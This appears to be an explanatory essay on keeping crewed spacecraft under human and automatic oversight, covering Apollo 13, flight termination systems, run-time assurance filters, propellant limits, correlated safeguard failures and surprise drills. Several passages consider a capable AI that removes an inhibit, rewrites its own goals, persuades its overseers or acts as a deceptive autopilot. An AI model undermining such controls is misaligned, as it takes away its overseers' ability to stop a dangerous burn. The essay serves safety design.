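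Apollo 13 shows what a crew needs to survive switching off their ship. After an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970, the crew shut down their command module and lived in the attached lunar module for about three and a half days. They survived because the lunar module had its own air, power and engine. Carbon dioxide still built up until engineers in Houston worked out how to adapt the command module's filters for use in the lunar module. A crew near Mars would have to wait up to 48 minutes for Earth to answer each question.

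The crew could also keep simple controls, independent of the flight system, for the fans, filters and heaters, and run the ship on them for a day every month or so. That would keep the crew practised and show whether they could manage without the system. Each test would take a day's work, and some equipment might be harder to restart than to leave running. A day without the system is also much easier than the months they might have to survive without it on a long voyage.

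In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He was talking about an AI takeover on Earth, possibly involving billions of AI agents. A spacecraft's crew at least know where the computers are and can reach the circuit breakers. But they may depend on those computers for breathable air, which people on Earth don't lose when they turn off a data centre.

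### What starships would need

All of this would be worse on an interstellar mission, because signals would take years to make the round trip and Earth could not diagnose a fault or send new software in time. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* summarises a review by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada. Ellery thinks that a craft exploring another star system would need AI of nearly human ability, and that on a voyage of a century or more it would also have to repair itself.

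Ellery thinks no existing AI can do this. Symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit logical rules, is predictable but breaks down when the task becomes too varied. Neural networks can learn and adapt, but they need large amounts of training data, which would be scarce around another star, and even their makers find it hard to see how they reach their results. Ellery favours hybrids of the two. A hybrid might give overseers some rules they could read, but they still wouldn't be able to follow the part that adapts to surprises.

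According to his review, existing AI can mostly handle guidance, navigation and control during the voyage, and the hard tasks are the repairs and the work at the destination. This helps overseers, because designers could leave the engines to simple, well-understood software and give the more capable AI other jobs. Repairs would make that separation difficult to maintain, because an AI allowed to rebuild the ship's wiring could also remove an inhibit, accidentally or deliberately.

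Andreas Hein, a space systems engineer, and the novelist Stephen Baxter consider probes with artificial general intelligence in a paper described in Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019). Such an AI performs a broad range of mental tasks roughly as well as people or better. One type, the "Philosopher" probe, would explore without a fixed mission, forming and testing its own hypotheses. It might run on a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would be beneficial.

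The machine measures benefit by its own scoring rule, so a proof of benefit can't show whether that rule was wrong to begin with. The machine can also change the rule. An overseer aboard such a craft could not judge an engine burn by comparing it with the mission's aims, because the craft would be setting those aims. Probes of this kind would normally fly without a crew, and nobody can build one yet. On a generation ship, whose passengers would live and die on the way, the overseers might be the great-grandchildren of the people who had approved the system.

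### What overseers can still do

Overseers don't need to understand a plan to enforce a simple limit on it. They can require the craft to stay at least 200 kilometres above Earth's atmosphere, reserve a set amount of propellant for the journey home, or keep its engines off within a certain distance of a station. Such limits are a strong defence against persuasion because even a brilliant explanation can't change how much propellant is left. Simple machines can enforce many of these limits too.

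Limits fail when the planners don't foresee a harm, or when many small actions add up to a large one. If no single burn may exceed 10 metres per second, 60 permitted burns can still change the craft's speed by 600 metres per second, so the overseers also need a limit on the total. Strict limits can also increase the delta-v a mission needs. A rule against ever burning towards Earth would add nearly 1 kilometre per second by ruling out a more efficient route to Mars. Even the 200-kilometre margin would reject that route, which passes only about 180 kilometres above the top of the atmosphere. A crew who wanted the saving would have to decide to relax the limit before hearing any argument for it from the system.

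Independent instruments would give the overseer some information that the system doesn't control. In the dive towards Earth, 3 metres per second of extra braking would put the craft about 260 kilometres out of position after a day. Earth would then appear about 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) out of place against the stars. A good marine sextant can measure an angle a tenth of that size. With a sextant, a table of predicted positions from a separate computer and a day to spare, an overseer could tell the clever manoeuvre from the deadly one while a correction of a few metres per second would still fix the course.

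An overseer could use the sextant to work out where the craft was heading, but not why or what the system would do next. The sextant would also be far less useful near a station, where overseers have only seconds to act.

For now, the software that flies crewed craft has none of the abilities that make these problems serious. The software on Crew Dragon and Starliner follows stored steps. It does not model the crew, recognise tests or argue. An overseer aboard either craft should worry much more about a wrong clock or a stuck thruster, and elaborate defences against a deceptive autopilot would only add weight.

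That will stop being true of any craft whose makers give a more capable system control of the engines. Some of the difficulty could come sooner, from planning on Earth. When NASA used AI to plan drives for the Perseverance rover, engineers could test the route first, with no crew waiting for an answer. If mission control used a similar system to plan burns for a crewed ship, the overseers could receive a plan that a person had approved but that nobody on Earth fully understood either.

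## Adding automatic safeguards and testing the whole arrangement

Overseers cannot stop a runaway that does its damage in less than about 15 seconds, and they will fail to stop some slower ones when they are tired, badly informed or asleep. Automatic safeguards can stop some of the runaways that overseers miss, but they also have their own ways of failing. A safeguard that shares a sensor or a power cable with the overseers can fail at the same time as the overseers do. A team therefore has to judge the overseers and the safeguards together.

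### Escape systems that start by themselves

A failing rocket can break up within seconds. NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft therefore requires equipment that monitors the rocket during the climb and automatically starts an abort when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. At a minimum, the crew must be able to escape if the rocket loses all thrust or if control of its attitude or path is lost. Dempsey and colleagues explain that Starliner's detection system is on the Atlas V rocket and monitors only the rocket.

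The standard counts three crewed rockets, one Space Shuttle and two Soyuz, that failed catastrophically on the pad or during the climb. The Shuttle had no escape system, and its crew died. Both Soyuz crews survived, as did a third Soyuz crew in October 2018. In one of the earlier Soyuz accidents, in 1983, fire on the launch pad burnt through the wiring for the escape signal, so controllers had to send it by radio.

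NASA warns that equipment can't detect every failure in advance. An escape system also can't stop a runaway craft. It only gets people off, and far from Earth they would have nowhere to go.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that strays towards a town is also a runaway, and machines have already replaced the human overseers who guarded against this. For decades, an officer on the ground tracked the rocket and sent a radio command to destroy it if it left its permitted corridor. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and could destroy a rocket needlessly.

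An automatic flight termination system is a box on the rocket that does the same job. It works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with rules that engineers loaded before launch, and triggers the rocket's destruction if it breaks one. According to NASA slides published by the United Nations space office (UNOOSA, 2019), removing the officer gains three to five seconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres per second covers 6 to 10 kilometres in that time, so the corridor can be wider and fewer recoverable rockets need to be destroyed.

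Cost was another reason to automate. A US Space Force commander estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that a launch needed about 16 ground systems with a human officer and about five with the automatic version. The ranges were cautious, running the system in shadow mode on several launches before first relying on it, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on February 19, 2017, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. NASA's own version made eight shadow flights. The automatic system took over the flight termination decision, which had to be made in seconds, while people kept the jobs they could do without hurry. Parker (2019), in *Autonomous Flight Termination System*, lists these jobs, which include confirming that the system holds the right rules, that the area is clear and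 that the weather is acceptable.

An automatic safeguard can trigger correctly and still fail to stop the rocket. Aerospace America reports that when SpaceX's first full Starship lost control in April 2023, its system automatically issued a destruct command. The charges went off, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. An overseer's cutoff could fail in the same way if the button and wiring work but the valve doesn't close fully, and a test that only checks whether the command was sent would miss this.

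NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of such boxes for uncrewed rockets worry most that the box will fail to destroy a dangerous rocket, so they let many internal errors trigger destruction. On a crewed rocket, no single fault can be allowed to destroy the rocket. The system must also start the crew's escape and give the capsule enough time to get clear before destroying the rocket. Several rockets use the same core software, the only one the Space Force had approved, so an undiscovered error could affect them all.

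The kind of box that triggers explosives on a runaway rocket, with its own sensors and power, could instead close a propellant valve when a crewed ship crosses a limit. Nobody would fit explosives to a crewed ship to stop it leaving orbit.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Engineers cannot check in advance how a large neural network will respond to every situation. In run-time assurance, they place a simpler program, which they can check, between the network and the engines. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which describes research at AFRL, explains two designs. The first predicts the path the craft would take under the network's command. If that path stays within safe limits, the program passes the command on. Otherwise, it switches to a verified backup controller. The second design changes the command as little as possible to keep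 the craft within the limits. Many satellites already have a crude form of run-time assurance called safe mode, in which a satellite with a fault turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact Earth.

Suppose a craft is approaching a station and must always be able to stop 10 metres short. A craft with speed v and braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so at distance d the program allows a speed only if

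v²/(2b) ≤ d − 10.

With braking of 0.2 metres per second squared, the speed limit at 100 metres is 6 metres per second. A computer can compare the spacecraft's speed with this limit many times a second, which no overseer could do.

The protection works only if the numbers in the program are correct. If half of the braking thrusters have failed and the program is still set for full braking, it will allow a speed of 6 metres per second, from which the craft needs 180 metres to stop. The craft will hit the station at 4 metres per second, faster than the cargo ship that punctured Mir.

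The program can also fail if it is given the wrong position. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two remedies for small drones with poor satellite navigation. Filtering the learned controller's commands did not measurably improve safety, but giving the controller a worst-case estimate of the situation and letting it choose its own response cut near-collisions by 90 percent. Both remedies used the same estimate, but the filter checked only one step ahead and interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps. The second remedy relies on the controller having learned to avoid collisions, so it would not help against a controller with an unintended aim.

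A filter can also allow a series of commands that are each harmless but together ruin the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most filters check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey. A spacecraft could avoid every collision while burning the propellant it needs to get home. The filter therefore also needs a limit that protects the propellant reserved for the return.

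Three recent trials have put learned programs in partial control of small satellites. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of an AI controller for a satellite's attitude. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and went into orbit in January 2025. A separate "Safety Cage" compared the satellite's readings with preset limits and could switch the AI off, leaving the satellite idle. Idling is safe for a satellite with nothing nearby, but it would be deadly for a descending lander.

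Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a network that had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too near the target, the network correctly turned the sensor away. A separate watchdog program estimated how well the network was about to perform. Its estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the sensor left the permitted range around its target at about 1,250 seconds. An overseer would have had nearly six minutes' warning, although this was a single, gradual event of a kind that had appeared in the watchdog's simulations. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet published results for the part of the system that intervenes.

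In the other trial, described in *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition network aboard a satellite and used it to point the satellite at the Moon. All three trials involved pointing, which is safer to test than travelling. For close manoeuvres around another craft, *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that a safety filter worked in simulation and on ground hardware. There seems to be no published case of run-time assurance stopping a runaway engine in orbit, so a team planning a crewed ship would rely on the mathematics and on ground tests.

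### Too little propellant, and permission that runs out

A craft can't leave if it doesn't have the propellant. The satellite in Lupu and colleagues' trial had no propulsion at all, so no error in its network could have sent it anywhere. A crewed ship needs some, and the amount follows from the delta-v formula:

propellant = empty mass × (e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed) − 1).

A ship that weighs 20 tonnes empty and has an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second gets 1.2 kilometres per second of delta-v from its full 10 tonnes of propellant. With only 820 kilograms, it gets 120 metres per second, which is enough to return from a low orbit (Gemini 8 used about 96) but not to climb far above it. If the rest of the propellant stays aboard behind a locked valve, the ship is heavier and needs about 1.2 tonnes in the open tank to get the same 120 metres per second.

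Limiting the available propellant is a good defence against a ship leaving orbit, but it protects poorly against nearer dangers. Enough propellant to bring the crew home is also enough to drop them into the atmosphere at the wrong time, and ramming a station takes much less. The limit can also strand a crew who need to go further in an emergency, and a locked valve may jam when they try to open it.

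Permission to fire the engine can also expire, with a timer restoring the inhibit unless the overseer renews the permission. The engine then stops even if the overseer has fainted. InnoCube's operators used a similar idea when they limited each AI experiment to 15 minutes.

How long a permission should last depends on the engine. On a craft with 300 metres per second of delta-v, a five-minute permission limits a runaway at 0.2 metres per second squared to 60 metres per second, which the crew can easily cancel. An engine that accelerates the same craft at 3 metres per second squared would empty the tank in 100 seconds. Its permission has to be shorter than 50 seconds, because after that the craft would not have enough propellant left to cancel the speed it had gained.

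Short permissions bring back the problem of repeated approval. If an overseer forgets 1 renewal in 100, a burn with ten renewals will stop early about 1 time in 10. The overseer may also renew a bad burn out of habit. The timer needs its own clock, because Starliner's was off by 11 hours, and a permission timed by it could have lapsed at once or lasted half a day.

### When a safeguard trips for no good reason

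On September 16, 2025, the main engine of Cygnus XL, a cargo ship carrying about 5 tonnes of supplies to the International Space Station, shut down early in two burns. NASA says engineers traced the shutdowns to a conservative safeguard in the ship's software settings, which had triggered an early warning and a safe shutdown. The ship arrived a day late, on September 18. NASA says the teams changed the length of the burns, while Spaceflight Now's *NG-23* reports that engineers adjusted the sensitivity of the fault-detection software. The teams may have done both.

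The false trips delayed the flight by only a day because the ship could coast while people worked out what had happened. But a lander that lost its engine during the descent would crash. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives NASA's limit for the risk of losing the crew as about 1 in 40 for the lunar part of the first landing missions. If a safeguard falsely shut down the engine in 1 of every 500 descents, and each shutdown killed the crew, this fault alone would account for 8 percent of the permitted risk.

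Designers often fit three sensors and require two to agree before stopping a burn. If each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 burn in 1,000, and they fail independently, two will give false alarms together in only about 3 burns in a million. But this would probably not have helped Cygnus XL, because the trouble was in a setting, and three sensors compared with the same over-strict limit would all have triggered a stop.

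Loosening the limit after a false trip makes the next real fault harder to catch, but it is the natural response, especially when a mission is waiting. DART's software went wrong partly because of a late change that nobody had tested well, so a team that loosens a limit should repeat the tests that justified the old one.

### Why two safeguards are often worth less than two

Suppose an automatic cut-off fails 1 time in 100 and the overseer fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in 1,000, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

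Suppose half of the cut-off's failures also blind the overseer, perhaps because both depend on the same motion sensor. In 1,000 runaways, the cut-off fails 10 times. In 5 of those, the overseer fails too. In the other 5, the overseer fails at the usual rate, which adds half a failure on average. Both safeguards therefore fail in 5.5 of 1,000 runaways, more than five times the figure the team would have claimed.

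If c is the cut-off's failure rate, o the overseer's and s the share of the cut-off's failures that also disable the overseer, both fail at the rate

c × (s + (1 − s) × o).

| Share of cut-off failures that also blind the overseer | Both fail, per 1,000 runaways, if the overseer otherwise fails 1 time in 10 | The same, if the overseer otherwise fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
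| 10 percent | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 5.05 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

Training the overseer to be ten times more reliable makes the pair ten times more reliable if the overseer and the automatic safeguard have no failures in common, but only 8 percent more reliable if they share half of their failures. In the second case, fitting a separate sensor that reduced the overlap to 10 percent would cut joint failures by about two-thirds without extra training. Teams that find a shared part should usually deal with it before spending more on drills.

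The automatic cut-off and the human overseer can fail together if they share components. A faulty shared sensor gives both the same wrong information. On DART, for example, collision avoidance used the same navigation data that had caused the problem. If a shared power supply fails, it can disable both the cut-off and the overseer's display. Shared software is the hardest to notice, because two computers that look separate may contain the same mistake. If the automatic cut-off and the overseer's button both close the same valve, neither will work if that valve jams.

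For this reason NASA wants designers of a crewed craft's electronics to bring more than a list of spare parts to reviews. NESC Academy's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* describes the evidence they should present, including a study of how each function can fail and a map of fault containment regions, the parts of the craft that should keep a fault from spreading to the rest. If the cut-off and the overseer's instruments are in the same region, the team can't assume that they will fail independently.

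A backup is safer if it works differently from the main system, but using it may leave the crew worse off. Soyuz capsules have a simple ballistic re-entry for use when the normal steering fails. According to NASA's standard, the crew of the station's sixth expedition came down this way, landed short of the landing zone, and had to wait while rescuers searched without an accurate position. The Soyuz later gained a locating system, which worked when another crew made a ballistic landing. Extra equipment also adds complexity and can make the craft less safe, according to the standard.

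### Testing people and machines together

The figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are assumptions until somebody measures them. The work can start on paper with a human error analysis. Analysts go through the overseer's task step by step, from noticing the motion to checking that the engine is off, and identify the mistakes people might make and what each would do to the craft.

One likely mistake is to close the small thrusters' valve instead of the main engine's. The main engine then keeps burning and the craft can no longer steer, which is worse than if the overseer had done nothing. Giving the two controls different shapes and placing them far apart would reduce that risk. NASA describes this sort of analysis as qualitative. It can show where errors are likely, but not that an overseer fails only 1 time in 10.

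Testing the whole arrangement requires a simulator that runs the real flight software. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the common shortcut of playing recorded data into the flight computer and checking that it responds. Recorded data doesn't change in response to commands, so it can't show whether a small error grows from one burn to the next or how an overseer's action affects the flight. A closed-loop test can show both, because each command changes the simulated craft's motion and the new motion goes back to the computer.

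The engineers ran thousands of their own tests on ordinary computers, then ten with the spacecraft's processor and eight that added its attitude-control electronics. The runs with the processor revealed an error in the pointing calculation and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle. After the flight, the engineers compared it with simulations that used the satellite's actual starting conditions. The two matched closely, with differences in attitude mostly below 5 degrees. This shows that the models were good, but not that anyone could have predicted the flight exactly. The engineers had not yet tested how the system responded to deliberately broken sensors or actuators.

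Fault injection is the part of testing that matters most for overseers. Testers can start with faults from the past cases: a clock that is hours off, a module that registers itself as undocked, a thruster stuck on, and a speed reading that is slightly wrong. They should then combine these with a frozen display, a lost radio link or a sleeping crew. They should also break each automatic safeguard in turn and see whether the overseer notices. Many runs should contain no fault, so that testers can also count false alarms.

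The crew shouldn't know which runs have a fault, and some drills should come without notice during an ordinary watch, with the engines inhibited. The pass mark needs two parts, the first of which is time. A stop that comes after the point of no return counts as a miss, even if the overseer did everything correctly. For the gentle push 100 metres from a station, the thrust must be cut within 22 seconds, including the hardware delay.

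The second is the number of misses, which takes many drills to measure reliably. An overseer who fails 1 time in 10 has a 73 percent chance of getting through three drills without a miss, and that chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until the 29th drill. If the team allows one miss, it needs 46 drills. With one surprise drill a week for each overseer, 29 drills would take more than half a year.

Showing that a cut-off fails at most 1 time in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, which is practical for a machine on a test bench. Showing directly that the crew and the cut-off together fail only 1 time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 joint trials, far too many for a crew. The team will therefore have to multiply the separate results and justify its estimate of how much the two safeguards share causes of failure. That estimate is probably the weakest number in the safety case, and outside reviewers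 should spend most of their time on it.

### Test landers that will not match the real ones

Even good tests can mislead if the craft that flies differs from the one tested. NASA's Inspector General made this criticism of the Artemis lunar landers in March 2026, in the same report that raised the dispute over Starship's manual control. That report, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, says that NASA is working to reduce hazards but that gaps remain in its testing and its analyses of crew survival.

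SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land an uncrewed craft on the Moon before carrying astronauts. SpacePolicyOnline reports that auditors found these flights do not follow the principle of "test like you fly". The test landers don't have to carry life support or airlocks, and SpaceX's doesn't need an elevator, although the crew will depend on one to get back to a cabin high above the ground. The test landers will also weigh a different amount from the crewed versions. Neither company has to demonstrate the whole return trip, from lift-off to docking.

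Weight affects both overseers and automatic safeguards. If the uncrewed test lander is a fifth lighter than the crewed one, it accelerates a quarter harder under the same thrust, so limits and reaction times that suit it may be wrong for the crewed lander. An uncrewed flight can't test overseers, but it could test their controls if the controls are aboard and someone on Earth operates them.

NASA officials told the auditors that they had left life support out of the tests after weighing risk, cost and schedule. The agency has also tightened some of the tests. SpaceX's original contract required only a "skeleton" lander that would not have to leave the surface. NASA later required the lander to lift off and fire its engines, though not to reach orbit, while Blue Origin's test includes reaching orbit. NASA can still learn a good deal about landing from an early flight with an incomplete lander.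 The auditors' criticism is most convincing for missing parts that the crew can't do without, since NASA would have no way to rescue the crew.

Later plans address some of this. In October NASA said that Blue Origin would add tests with people operating the system and an uncrewed flight of its full mission profile. The Earth-orbit mission in 2027 will also help. According to NASA's description from July, Blue Origin's test lander will carry the main electronics, flight software and life support of the crewed design, and up to two astronauts will go inside. Nobody will enter SpaceX's test lander, but its software will control the joined craft while astronauts are in the docked Orion capsule. Those astronauts will be in nearly the same position as an overseer, so the mission would be a good opportunity to test whether they can stop the software.

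### A checklist for accepting a human safeguard

A team should answer these questions separately for each kind of runaway and each phase of flight. If any answer is no, the team should not count on the overseers in that case, and should instead rely on an inhibit or an automatic cut-off, or change the flight plan.

- Can the slowest overseer on the roster stop the craft before the point of no return, counting the time the hardware takes?
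- Will someone be awake and within reach of the control whenever the engines are able to fire?
- Does the control still work if the flight computer has frozen or keeps sending the wrong command?
- Can the overseer see the motion on something that shares no sensor, power supply or software with that computer?
- Would the crew survive a needless stop?
- Has the team listed everything the overseer and the automatic cut-off have in common, down to the last valve, and included it in the failure rate?
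- Have the overseers passed enough surprise drills, with real flight software and injected faults, to support the rate the team claims for them?
- Did the tests use the same controls, software and weight as the craft that will carry people?
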